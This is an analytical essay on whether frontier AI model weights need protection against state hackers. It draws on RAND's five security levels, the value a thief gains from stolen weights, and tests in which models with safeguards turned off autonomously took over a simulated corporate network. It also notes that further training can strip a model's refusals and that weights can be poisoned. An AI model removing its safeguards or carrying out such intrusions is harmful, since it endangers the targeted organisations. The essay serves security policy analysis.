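# Do the frontier AI models of 2025 to 2027 already need protection against state attackers?

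## Model weights, state attackers and the five security levels

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and they hold whatever the model has learned. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models that existed when it was developed. People disagree about how well developers should guard the weights of such models against state attackers, meaning government intelligence and cyber services and the groups that work for them. Some national-security writers, former officials and security researchers hold that today's models are already valuable enough to a hostile state to need the strongest protection known. Others reply that a stolen model would add little to what a state can already do or obtain, that such protection is slow and costly, and that it would increase secrecy. The dispute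 became pressing in December 2026, when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) reported that two of the leading developers lack sufficient protection against state hackers while their models keep growing more capable.

### What a copy of the weights gives a thief

Most of this debate takes its vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. The report focuses on weights partly because models are expensive to train but cheap to run. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.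 Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and doesn't need the data or methods used in it.

The thief then needs only chips to run the model on and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fill. With more chips, more copies can work at once. The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights. Many engineers have to know it, any of them could memorize it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights anyway.

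The developer also cannot supervise or recall a stolen copy. Its filters, logs and power to suspend accounts do not cover a copy running on someone else's machines, and further training can usually remove the refusals the developer trained into the model. RAND cited Meta's language model, which leaked online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. RAND counted at least one of these, and arguably both, as the irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

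Several neighbouring problems get mixed up with theft, and they call for different defences.

The most familiar threat is misuse through the developer's own service. A state's hackers can open accounts under false names and use the model like any other customer. But the developer still sees their requests and can refuse them or close the account. Better security for the weights does not prevent this kind of misuse, and RAND left it out of its analysis.

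Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It transfers some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. RAND included it among the ways to attack a model because its scope covered mimicry as well as copying. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 gave even the most capable state operations only about an even chance of making distillation work, and they noted that this estimate could change very quickly. Distillation matters to the argument mainly because a state that can distil well has less reason to steal the weights.

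Sabotage means changing the weights rather than copying them. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* warned that altered or "poisoned" weights can make a model's output wrong and, in the extreme, dangerous. The size of the weights helps defend against theft, because terabytes leaving a building are easier to notice and a developer can cap how fast data flows out. That cap may not stop a saboteur, who sends data in, and perhaps not much of it. RAND set aside the protection of a model's integrity as a separate task, although some of its recommended measures, such as frequent integrity checks, would also help with that. A high score on RAND's scale would therefore be weak evidence that nobody had tampered with the model. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, nonetheless described the scale as a measure of protection from theft, tampering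 and exploitation alike.

A spy can also steal algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how for training a model. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel from July 2026, these are scattered across source code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and a short chat or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A developer could therefore protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead. The sequel lists 44 attack vectors and defines five security levels, separate from those for weights.

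### How RAND built its scale

The 2024 study is based on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight in security and six in other senior posts. Six were government security specialists, six came from the wider security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND used their help to compile 38 attack vectors, its term for distinct ways to get closer to the weights. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers, planted employees and armed break-in. The researchers included a vector if they found a real case of its successful use, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if a majority of the experts who commented called it nascent but likely.

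The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each of five classes of attacker, from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary security. The operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't obtain them. Because many experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, each score is a rough midpoint of their opinions rather than a calculated mean.

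The five classes of attacker are called operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and each includes the abilities of all the classes below it. A system is at a given security level, SL1 to SL5, if it can probably withstand the attacker class with the same number. For each level, the table gives RAND's wording, the upper limit of the attacker's means and an invented example.

| Level and attacker | The system... | The attacker's means, at most | Example |
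|---|---|---|---|
| SL1, OC1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000, no prior infrastructure | A hobbyist tries common passwords on hundreds of companies |
| SL2, OC2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000, personal hacking infrastructure | A freelance criminal sends staff fake login pages and moves on if nobody bites |
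| SL3, OC3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, major infrastructure; or an insider with fewer means but real access | A ransomware gang picks out the developer, or an angry researcher copies files |
| SL4, OC4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | 100 people from several trades, a year, $10 million, vast infrastructure and state resources | An intelligence service puts the developer on its yearly list of targets |
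| SL5, OC5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" of the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, access built up over decades | A government makes the weights a national goal and places agents on the staff |

RAND used the scores to assign each security measure to the lowest level whose attacker had more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the attack vector that the measure blocks. It then adjusted the assignments in further rounds with the experts. The threat shifts to states between SL3 and SL4. The table of scores shows nine vectors that are out of reach for every attacker below OC4 (the text counts eight), including planted job candidates, hidden backdoors in the access-control system and side-channel attacks, which read secrets from signals a machine unintentionally gives off.

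A security level is an outcome, while the list of measures that goes with it, which RAND called a benchmark, estimates the minimum that a system at that level would need. RAND warned against using the list as a compliance standard. A developer could implement every measure listed for SL4 and still lose its weights to an ordinary state operation through a second, badly guarded copy. So when somebody says that a company "is at SL3", it is worth checking whether they mean that it achieves the outcome or that it has implemented the listed measures.

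### "Likely" and "plausibly"

None of the definitions guarantees safety. At the first four levels, the system can "likely" thwart the attacker, and at SL2 and SL4 this covers only "most" of the attacker's operations. RAND put no number on "likely", but if it meant, for illustration, a 90% chance of stopping any one attempt, the chance of stopping ten independent attempts would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that stops one phishing campaign will probably stop the next. Repeated attempts still matter, particularly at SL4, because the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred standard operations a year. They spread these over many targets, but a developer of frontier models could easily attract several.

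The wording is weaker for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. This phrase describes how defensible the claim is, not how likely the system is to succeed. RAND had good reasons for the weaker wording. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that the public never hears of the vast majority of such operations, so nobody outside government can check a defence against the record. The experts also disagreed about SL4 and SL5, though they largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. Some thought that the SL3 measures would already suffice against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

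The gap between SL4 and SL5 depends more on the priority a state gives the operation than on which state is attacking. The same government, with the same hackers, can appear in both rows of the table. In a standard operation, it assigns a hundred people for a year. In a top-priority operation, it commits ten times the people, a hundred times the money and several years, and accepts risks it would otherwise avoid. The experts estimated that a standard operation had a 20–40% chance of reaching into an air-gapped network (one with no connection to the outside), and a top-priority one 60–80%. They gave the same two estimates for an armed break-in. The chance of getting the attacker's candidate hired at the company rose from 40–60% to more than 80%.

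Even the most capable states run only a handful of top-priority operations. Whether a model needs SL5 therefore depends on whether it is valuable enough for some government to devote one of them to it, and not only on whether China or Russia has hackers of the highest class.

RAND listed considerations for deciding which security level a model needs, but declined to assign levels to particular models. The considerations include what the model can do, whether that threatens national security or competitiveness, and whether comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. RAND also noted a lively debate over whether some models need securing at all. Its 2026 framework for algorithmic insights likewise sets out what protection would take if an organisation wants it, so the case for protecting today's models has to come from other sources.

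### The argument in five premises

Advocates rarely spell the case out in full. It needs five premises:

1. A current model would add much to a state's power.
2. The state could not soon get the same capability in another way.
3. The state could steal the weights at today's level of security.
4. Protection is feasible at a bearable cost.
5. Protection does not do greater harm than the theft it prevents.

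The first premise is about marginal uplift: how much more a state could do with the model than with the people, tools and other models that it already has. A model may be an excellent hacker and still add little to a service with thousands of excellent hackers. One figure in RAND cuts both ways here. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied in 2023 that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Such a workforce makes theft more likely to succeed, which helps the third premise. It also makes it less obvious that China would gain much from a model's help with hacking, which hurts the first. (A defender of the first premise can answer that the gain may lie elsewhere, in weapons research or in building the next model.)

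The second premise concerns how long a stolen model gives a state an advantage. The advantage lasts only until the state would have had an equally good model anyway, by training one, distilling one or downloading an open-weight model, whose weights are available to anyone. This interval is the thief's lead. If it is a few weeks, even a very powerful model may not be worth an elaborate defence against theft.

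The third premise gets the least public argument, but it has two parts that people tend to merge. A state must be able to take the weights, and it must want them enough to try. The fourth and fifth premises are about the remedy. Protection might be so expensive, and slow work so much, that a developer falls behind the rivals it fears. Or protection might succeed and leave a powerful technology under the control of a few people whom no outsider can check.

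Someone who firmly rejects any one of the five has reason to reject the conclusion. But none of them is a plain yes or no, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A rough inequality shows how:

$$(p_0 - p_1) \cdot V \cdot T > C + H$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance of theft at today's security and $p_1$ the chance after the improvement, $V$ is the harm that the thief could do with the model per month, $T$ is the thief's lead in months, $C$ is the cost of protection and $H$ is the harm that protection does. If the lead shrinks from twelve months to six, the model has to be twice as dangerous to justify the same effort. The left side depends on how much the chance of theft falls, so an expensive measure that lowers it from 80% to 75% achieves little, however alarming 80% is. Among other things, the inequality leaves out that $V$ will change if the thief uses the model to build a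 better one. But it shows how two people can agree that a state could steal a developer's model tomorrow and still disagree about whether to do anything costly to prevent it.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Frontier models need protection against states" can mean at least three things.

The most demanding claim is that current models already warrant SL5. It holds only if a leading power would use one of its few top-priority operations to steal a model that exists today, and if losing that model would be grave enough to justify extreme precautions, including keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except in production use. If the 2024 assessment still holds and nobody can reach SL5, defenders of the claim also have to say what developers should do with a model they cannot protect to that level: keep it off the internet, delay it, or run it and accept the risk.

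It is much easier to argue that current models warrant SL4 now. A standard operation costs a state up to $10 million, and GPT-4 reportedly cost nearly eight times that to train several years ago. A state could find such a theft commercially worthwhile even if it didn't believe the model would shift the balance of power between states. But a model can be worth stealing without being worth the high cost of SL4, and if the loss would fall mostly on the developer's shareholders, the decision whether to pay for that protection might reasonably be theirs.

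The remaining claim is that work on SL5 must start now for the sake of later models. It rests on a forecast that some future model will be worth a top-priority operation, and on an estimate of how long the protection takes to build. RAND suggested in 2024 that the critical measures might take around five years to develop and deploy, and advised starting soon. If that estimate is about right, a developer that begins in December 2026 would finish near the end of 2031. Someone who thinks SL3 is enough for every model on the market today could still find this claim persuasive. Critics could doubt the forecast, or argue that hardware designed around today's models will not suit the later ones that need the protection.

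People often mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for another. For example, news that a developer falls short of SL4 supports the third premise, that a state could steal the weights, but it does little to show whether the right response is SL5 at once, SL4 at once, or a research programme. That choice depends far more on how much present and future models are worth to the state that takes them.

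## What it would mean for a model to be strategically decisive

The premise that a current model would add much to a state's power is hard to test without a scale for "much". Writers call models valuable, critical, strategic or decisive, often in the same article and without explaining the difference. It helps to sort their claims into four grades, each with its own test.

| Grade | Test | What would count against it |
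|---|---|---|
| Commercially valuable | Would the thief's companies gain more than the theft costs, or would the owner lose sales? | The thief cannot run the model cheaply enough to compete |
| Tactically useful | Would particular operations succeed that the state's own people and tools would have failed at? | The state already succeeds at them |
| Strategically important | Would a rival government that learned of the theft have to change its defence plans or spending for years? | Routine measures would absorb the loss |
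| Strategically decisive | Could the thief win a confrontation it would otherwise have lost, before its rival could restore the balance? | The rival has time to respond, or the thief lacks some other ingredient |

A grade describes a theft by a particular state at a particular time, so the same file can be decisive for one government and nearly worthless to another. The grades aren't strictly cumulative, since something with no market can still be decisive. They also rank only power between states, so they leave out harms like a terrorist group using a model to start an epidemic, which might kill millions without any state gaining on another.

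### Four hard cases

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. A state can use one in many operations at little extra cost, as RAND (2024) noted, but each use risks exposing it. A handful is therefore tactically useful, while thousands, covering the software that power grids and armies run on, could be strategically important because a rival would have to rebuild its defences. To be decisive, they would have to cause disruption that the attacker could exploit before the victim recovered, for example by completing an invasion. Large damage alone is not enough. The NotPetya attack cost more than $10 billion, by one estimate in RAND's report, but it did not decide a contest between states.

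The number of zero-days the thief already has also matters. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, discussed China's supply in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). China requires any researcher or organisation with a footprint in the country to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers. Nevo guessed that this gives China dozens or hundreds of zero-days. Another hundred would therefore add less to China's capabilities than to those of a state that had none.

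It is harder to judge how decisive breaking an encryption standard would be, and the possibility is no longer purely hypothetical. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) did not name the systems or describe the discoveries (Paoletto 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Experts said they had no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

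So by the agencies' own description, the disclosed discoveries are not decisive. A practical break of a widely used standard that only one state knew about would be at least strategically important, and it could be decisive if it exposed a rival's military orders in wartime. Much of the break's value depends on secrecy, because a rival that learns of it will change its encryption. But new encryption won't protect messages that a spy has already recorded. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are collecting data now to unlock later.

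A stolen jet-engine design is commercially valuable, and it could become strategically important to an air force that lacks good engines. But turning the design into working engines takes years, because the thief still needs the alloys, the tooling and experienced staff. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, observed in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that the machines that print the most advanced computer chips are also hard to build even from stolen designs, and that keeping them running takes decades of experience.

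A thief with suitable chips can run stolen model weights at once, but the weights contain little of the knowledge needed to build a better model. Banerjee writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen weights reveal the architecture and not much else about how the developer made them.

A nuclear weapon design can be decisive for a state that has plutonium but no bomb, and whose hostile neighbour has no bomb either. It does little for a state that already has a modern arsenal or that has no fissile material. For AI, chips partly play the role of fissile material. A state with plenty of chips can turn stolen weights into a large workforce at once, while a state short of chips gets a smaller one. Some advocates compare model weights to a finished bomb, which favours their case more than comparing them to a design would, because a finished bomb needs no further scarce ingredient.

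### Claims about models that already exist

Lohn made the most cautious claim about present models in testimony on 30 April 2026 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He said that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were growing. Leading models had begun to provide a "tactical advantage", especially in cybersecurity. Anthropic had not released its new model Mythos, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. AI companies also held a backlog of thousands of new vulnerabilities, which made them even more attractive targets.

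Two of these motives are weak evidence that the weights have lasting value. Curiosity about a closed model fades once its developer or a competitor sells a similar one. A spy who wants the backlog can steal the list, which is a far smaller file than the model. The cybersecurity advantage is the motive most directly tied to the weights, because a state could keep using a stolen model to find new flaws.

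Lohn also gave reasons for China to be wary of American models. In his account, American companies race to build the most capable systems, while China aims to spread cheap and adequate ones as widely as possible. The Chinese government blocks American AI services and may also fear that a foreign model carries its designers' views, or a hidden trigger they could use. Lohn was sure that China was taking steps to acquire the technology anyway, but he called the risk that AI would greatly increase China's capacity for intrusion "more hypothetical than realized" so far.

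His testimony therefore supports the grade "tactically useful" for the best models of spring 2026, and it also supports a benefit to Chinese industry. His proposed remedies fit that grade. He wanted mandatory cybersecurity measures for large developers, and he wanted Congress to demand assurances that these developers could protect their technology before giving them public support, but he did not ask for protection against a state's top-priority operations.

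Heiding and Inglis's *America's Endangered AI* (*Foreign Affairs*, March 2026) made the much larger claim that training clusters and stores of weights concentrate "enormous economic and strategic value". It supported this mostly with commercial history. Chinese hackers broke into the Canadian telecoms company Nortel in 2004. Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, and its Chinese competitor Huawei expanded into the market it left. In 2011, China's Sinovel took wind-turbine software from American Superconductor, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and stock value. Heiding and Inglis also cited a catalogue of more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024.

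This is good evidence that China steals technology and that the victims can suffer badly, but weaker evidence about strategic value. The article gives the order of events at Nortel without showing that the theft caused the bankruptcy, and a list of serious thefts cannot show how often defences held. Yet Heiding and Inglis concluded that, without better defences, "China will triumph thanks to the United States’ own inventions". The loss of wind-turbine software does little to support that claim of decisiveness. In their opening example, which concerns AI directly, Chinese operators used Anthropic's models in 2025 to attack around 30 organisations. But they had not stolen the weights, so the case shows that hackers find a model useful and leaves open what a stolen copy would add.

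On 30 November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher called the security of frontier labs a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*. This implies that the labs' security is at least strategically important, since the government could leave a company to bear a purely commercial loss itself.

### Claims about models to come

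In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be "utterly decisive in international military competition". He did not think this of the models of his day. He wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the underlying recipe would not do much for the Chinese government.

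His argument for decisiveness depends on AI that can do AI research:

1. A developer trains a model that can replace its own researchers.
2. A state that is well behind steals the weights and runs many copies.
3. The copies automate that state's research, and each model they produce helps to build a better one.
4. The original developer's lead disappears, and even a few months' advantage in reaching superintelligence could then settle a military contest.

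If every step of the argument holds, the theft passes the test for the top grade, and the thief could gain far more than the stolen model's abilities. The argument's weakest point may be the supply of chips, since automated researchers need computing power for their experiments. Aschenbrenner thought China might well outbuild the United States in large computing clusters, whereas Lohn described China as temporarily accepting chip shortages to promote its own suppliers.

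Aschenbrenner wanted work on weight security to begin in 2024 anyway, because he expected it to take many years. He thought protecting algorithmic insights was more urgent, because developers were already working out the methods behind future systems. He estimated that having these methods could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He therefore distinguished the insights, which were already valuable, from the weights, which he expected to become valuable later. His low opinion of GPT-4 can't be extended to the models of December 2026, because he considered it a real possibility that AI would match people at most intellectual work within three or four years, and more than two of those years have passed.

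Other writers distinguish less carefully between what models can do now and what they may do later. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, published in The Cipher Brief before the White House released its AI Action Plan in 2025, Covino and Delaney argued that the real danger is the theft of internal models, which developers test or use without releasing them. As evidence of present ability, they cited a model that carried out more than 246 distinct actions to break into a simulation of the credit agency Equifax's network. They also reported that models' success rate on real programming tasks had risen from 20% to 70% in about a year.

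Covino and Delaney fear theft mainly because of what internal models "will likely" be able to do. A stolen model might help Chinese developers build the next generation. They could also distil it into smaller, cheaper models and so get around American limits on chip exports. Covino and Delaney thought this could bring China lasting technological parity. That is a claim of strategic importance rather than decisiveness, since parity is not dominance. The test results do not establish even this claim, because they describe what models could do in early 2025, while the argument needs internal models that are well ahead of the released ones and good at AI research in particular. Internal models may well meet both conditions, but showing that they do would take separate evidence.

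Banerjee is fairly sceptical but accepts the same condition. Banerjee doubts that a state could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, other governments would not pay much for a copy either. These doubts apply even to the lowest grade, at least as far as the thief's own profit goes. But Banerjee sees decent value in an unreleased model that speeds up research, because a model that made the developer's research five times faster could do the same for the thief.

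*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) shows most clearly the shift from claims about future models to claims about present ones. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, proposed three tiers of regulation. Only "high-risk" models would need government-audited data centres, staff with security clearances, and a classification system that treats the models as state secrets. The criteria would include autonomous decision-making, strategic planning, dual-use potential and how firmly a model keeps its goals under pressure. Arnold left a government task force to define the boundaries between tiers, and he did not name any current model as high-risk. The proposal is therefore conditional, and someone who thinks poorly of today's models could accept it.

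His surrounding argument is less conditional. He began with systems that may one day exceed human intelligence and the fear that China could use advanced artificial general intelligence to gain "a strategic monopoly on global power". He then compared today's labs to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons labs, and described them as "already operating as strategic sites targeted by rival intelligence services". But spies also target makers of wind turbines, so their interest shows that they expect to find something valuable, which could be commercial secrets, early research or a model that would change the balance of power.

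Arnold did give one sound reason to prepare now for future models. Secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months, so a government that waits for a decisive model will protect it too late. This supports starting the work early, but it does not show that current models already need that protection. The abilities of today's models matter to the timing mostly as evidence of how quickly models are improving.

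### What RAND's authors claim

RAND's 2024 report does not find that frontier models need SL5, although some readers infer this from the level's existence. Advocates rely heavily on the report's scale, but RAND wrote that its security levels do not "in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". The study excluded models "whose weights are not deemed critical to secure", so it covered only models that somebody had already judged to need protection. It also described assessing whether a model poses a large risk to society as a nascent field.

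RAND's best-known recommendation, to start investing enough for "sufficient security" immediately, is conditional on AI systems rapidly becoming more capable over the next few years. By December 2026, it would be hard to argue that they haven't. But RAND did not say which level of security would be sufficient. The nearest it came to unconditional advice was that organisations building models with unprecedented capabilities should have a clear plan for securing even more capable ones.

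RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights was more explicit about not judging whether a given security level is worth its costs, which it said depends on the insight, the adversary and the future course of AI. It mentioned that a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. The study counted insights among the most strategically valuable assets in AI and warned that a leak could save an adversary years of work, but it did not set a required level on that basis.

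Nevo has gone further when speaking for himself. When RAND published an interim version of the weights report in 2023, he said he was not worried about the models of the time. But it seemed "eminently plausible" to him that models would have significant national security importance within two years, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. He mentioned their possible misuse for biological weapons. Those two years ended in 2025, and only measurements of what models add to existing abilities can show whether he was right.

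By August 2024, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo expected models to become this important in the "very near future". Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model would lose its value once the next generation overtook it. Nevo answered that a theft might still give a country "years of advantage", but that he worried most about somebody using a model to do something terrible. A model that can help with that remains dangerous after its developer has built a better one.

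This argument doesn't depend on the top grade, a shift of power between states, or a long lead over the developer. It would lose most of its force only if anyone could download an equally dangerous model, or if defences against the particular harm improved. It also concerns terrorists and rogue states at least as much as China, and some of them are much weaker than the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. Someone who shares Nevo's main worry could therefore want strong protection for a model that makes little difference to a great power.

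### Whether "decisive" rests on analogy

A critic can fairly object that advocates use comparisons to argue that models are decisive and rarely measure whether they are. Aschenbrenner asked readers to imagine the Nazis with an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. Arnold drew a comparison with nuclear facilities, and Heiding and Inglis drew one with Nortel. None of them estimated how much more a state could do with a particular model than without it. Covino and Delaney gave figures, but for models working alone. Lohn noted that the AI company XBow had found more software flaws than any human on a public leaderboard, but a large intelligence service is much harder to outperform than the best individual.

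In 2023, Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and others made a similar complaint about open-weight models in a Stanford policy brief quoted by VentureBeat. They held that the critical question was marginal risk, meaning the risk these models add compared with closed models or existing technology, and found the evidence for it "quite limited". For theft by states, a proper test would give similar teams the same tasks with and without the model. Someone would then have to estimate how quickly a rival could respond, and whether the difference in the teams' results would change the outcome of a conflict. The last step is the hardest, and a high score on a hacking test cannot replace it.

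The nuclear comparison also fits released models less well than internal ones. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the 2024 report, pointed out in *The AI Security Landscape* that the top AI developers are essentially startups whose product is connected to the internet for the whole world to use, unlike a centrifuge in an isolated location. He meant that such a product is very hard to defend. But the same access lets a hostile state get part of a released model's value by opening an account, which nobody can do with a centrifuge.

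Advocates can answer that waiting for measurements is dangerous. Aschenbrenner recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard urged secrecy about nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, years before anyone had built a bomb, and that most of his colleagues rebuffed him. This is a reasonable precedent for acting early, but Szilard had preliminary measurements suggesting that each fission released at least two neutrons, which made a chain reaction plausible. The closest equivalent for AI would be a measured increase in the speed of AI research when a model does much of the work, which would be better evidence of decisiveness for a government than any comparison with Los Alamos.

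Advocates can also reply more simply that strategic importance is enough to justify protection. Governments closely guard the blueprints of bombers and submarines, although losing one set would probably not give a rival victory. The inequality from the previous section also doesn't require a model to be decisive. A moderate harm that lasts a long time can justify protection if the protection is cheap enough.

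The encryption warning gives this reply some current support. Matishak and Martin reported that after the AI companies disclosed their discoveries, the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. Eight large technology companies backed the change. A government was changing its defence plans partly because of what AI companies had found, which is close to the test for strategic importance. The evidence applies less directly to weights, because a thief could steal a discovery as a short document. The threat of quantum computers was also already a reason to make the same move. Still, a state that held a model capable of such discoveries might make the next one itself and keep it secret.

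Even so, the lower grade, strategic importance, justifies less protection than many advocates want. A strategically important model could easily be worth one of a leading power's many standard operations. But the state can run only a few top-priority operations, and it would have to choose the model over targets such as a rival's nuclear forces. Strategic importance is therefore a good argument for SL4, but it is not enough on its own to justify SL5.

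## How much today's models add to what a state can already do

The first premise of the case for protection, that a current model would add much to a state's power, depends on marginal uplift. For a given task, this is

$$U = P(B + m) - P(B)$$

where $B$ is everything the state already has, including its expert hackers, mathematicians, weapons scientists and other models, $m$ is the stolen model and $P$ is the chance that the state succeeds.

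A model's effect on novices sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much it helps a state. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of completing some task from 5% to 40%. An expert team that already succeeds 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points from the same model. But on a problem that has defeated experts for years, they may get more out of a model than a beginner could, because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. For example, a cryptographer might be able to finish a partial proof that would be useless to a novice.

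### Anthropic's prediction in 2024

Anthropic once based part of its security policy on the premise that its models would add little to what some state attackers could already do. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 15 October 2024, set out which attackers the company had to withstand under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard. These included criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new methods of attack or through insiders. Anthropic's reason for leaving those programmes out was that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm".

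This judgement was based on how useful the model would be to a state. Anthropic claimed that a model at this level did not need protection against state attackers, not that it could keep them out. The judgement was also a prediction, because it relied on tests that had not yet been done. A model that turned out to help states would have needed stronger safeguards.

The policy set its formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research. It listed hacking as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for it. So the prediction needs checking separately for each field. It could have been right about the dangers Anthropic mainly had in mind in 2024, and about that year's models, and still be wrong about a model that is good at hacking or mathematics in December 2026.

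### Hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not tell from its tests at the time whether Mythos could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

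It then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months building it (Faisal, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, 2026). Its designers modelled the likely threats and put the design through a security review (the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). A model had to find its own way in, because nobody had planted one.

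The institute published the results on 1 December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. Both worked without human help and did original security research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The result is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out its "Critical" cyber rating for Astra.

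Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack, and they matter to different degrees for a state that has stolen the weights:

- The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That makes the result a poor guide to what a customer can do with the public version, but a good guide to theft, because a thief can remove safeguards too.
- A setup error gave the models extra access at the start. This flatters them, although a state often begins with some access of its own, such as a stolen password or a recruited employee.
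- Nobody was defending the network. This is the most serious limitation. A military network or a large telecoms company has staff who look for intruders, and a model that works noisily might get in and be thrown out within the hour.

If the true success rate on Zero Energy were 78%, a model would win 12 out of 12 runs only about one time in twenty, so the rate is probably at least that high. Although few, the runs are good evidence that the models can reliably break into this network. They are much weaker evidence about what share of real networks the models could enter, because every run attacked the same one.

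A success rate also doesn't measure uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what a state can already do. A good team of government hackers might also have broken into Zero Energy, given some weeks. To measure uplift, someone would have to send a state's own operators against such a network with and without the model. The published result is most directly about cost, since the model did for $168 a job that would otherwise occupy skilled and expensive people. That makes a large difference to a state that wants to attack thousands of networks, but little to one that cares about a single target and can afford to spend millions on it.

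A second test gives some idea of how much the models still can't do. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to try GPT-6 Astra on 226 offensive challenges built on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), against 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a very fast improvement between models, but it left 140 challenges unsolved. A service whose experts can solve many of those 140 would still need its experts, but the comparison lacks data on whether they can.

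In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find on Mythos Preview. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, which means turning them into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, and they found many flaws, but spending on the search rose steeply at the same time. A state deciding whether to steal the model faces the same difficulty, because it would have to know how many flaws its own researchers would find with the same money.

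Critics raised further doubts about Mythos. Some pointed out to Epoch's readers that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release.

Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who objected that the conditions of Anthropic's tests, and humans' role in them, were unclear. The Astra models worked alone in the December tests, but this does not establish what role humans played in the tests of Mythos.

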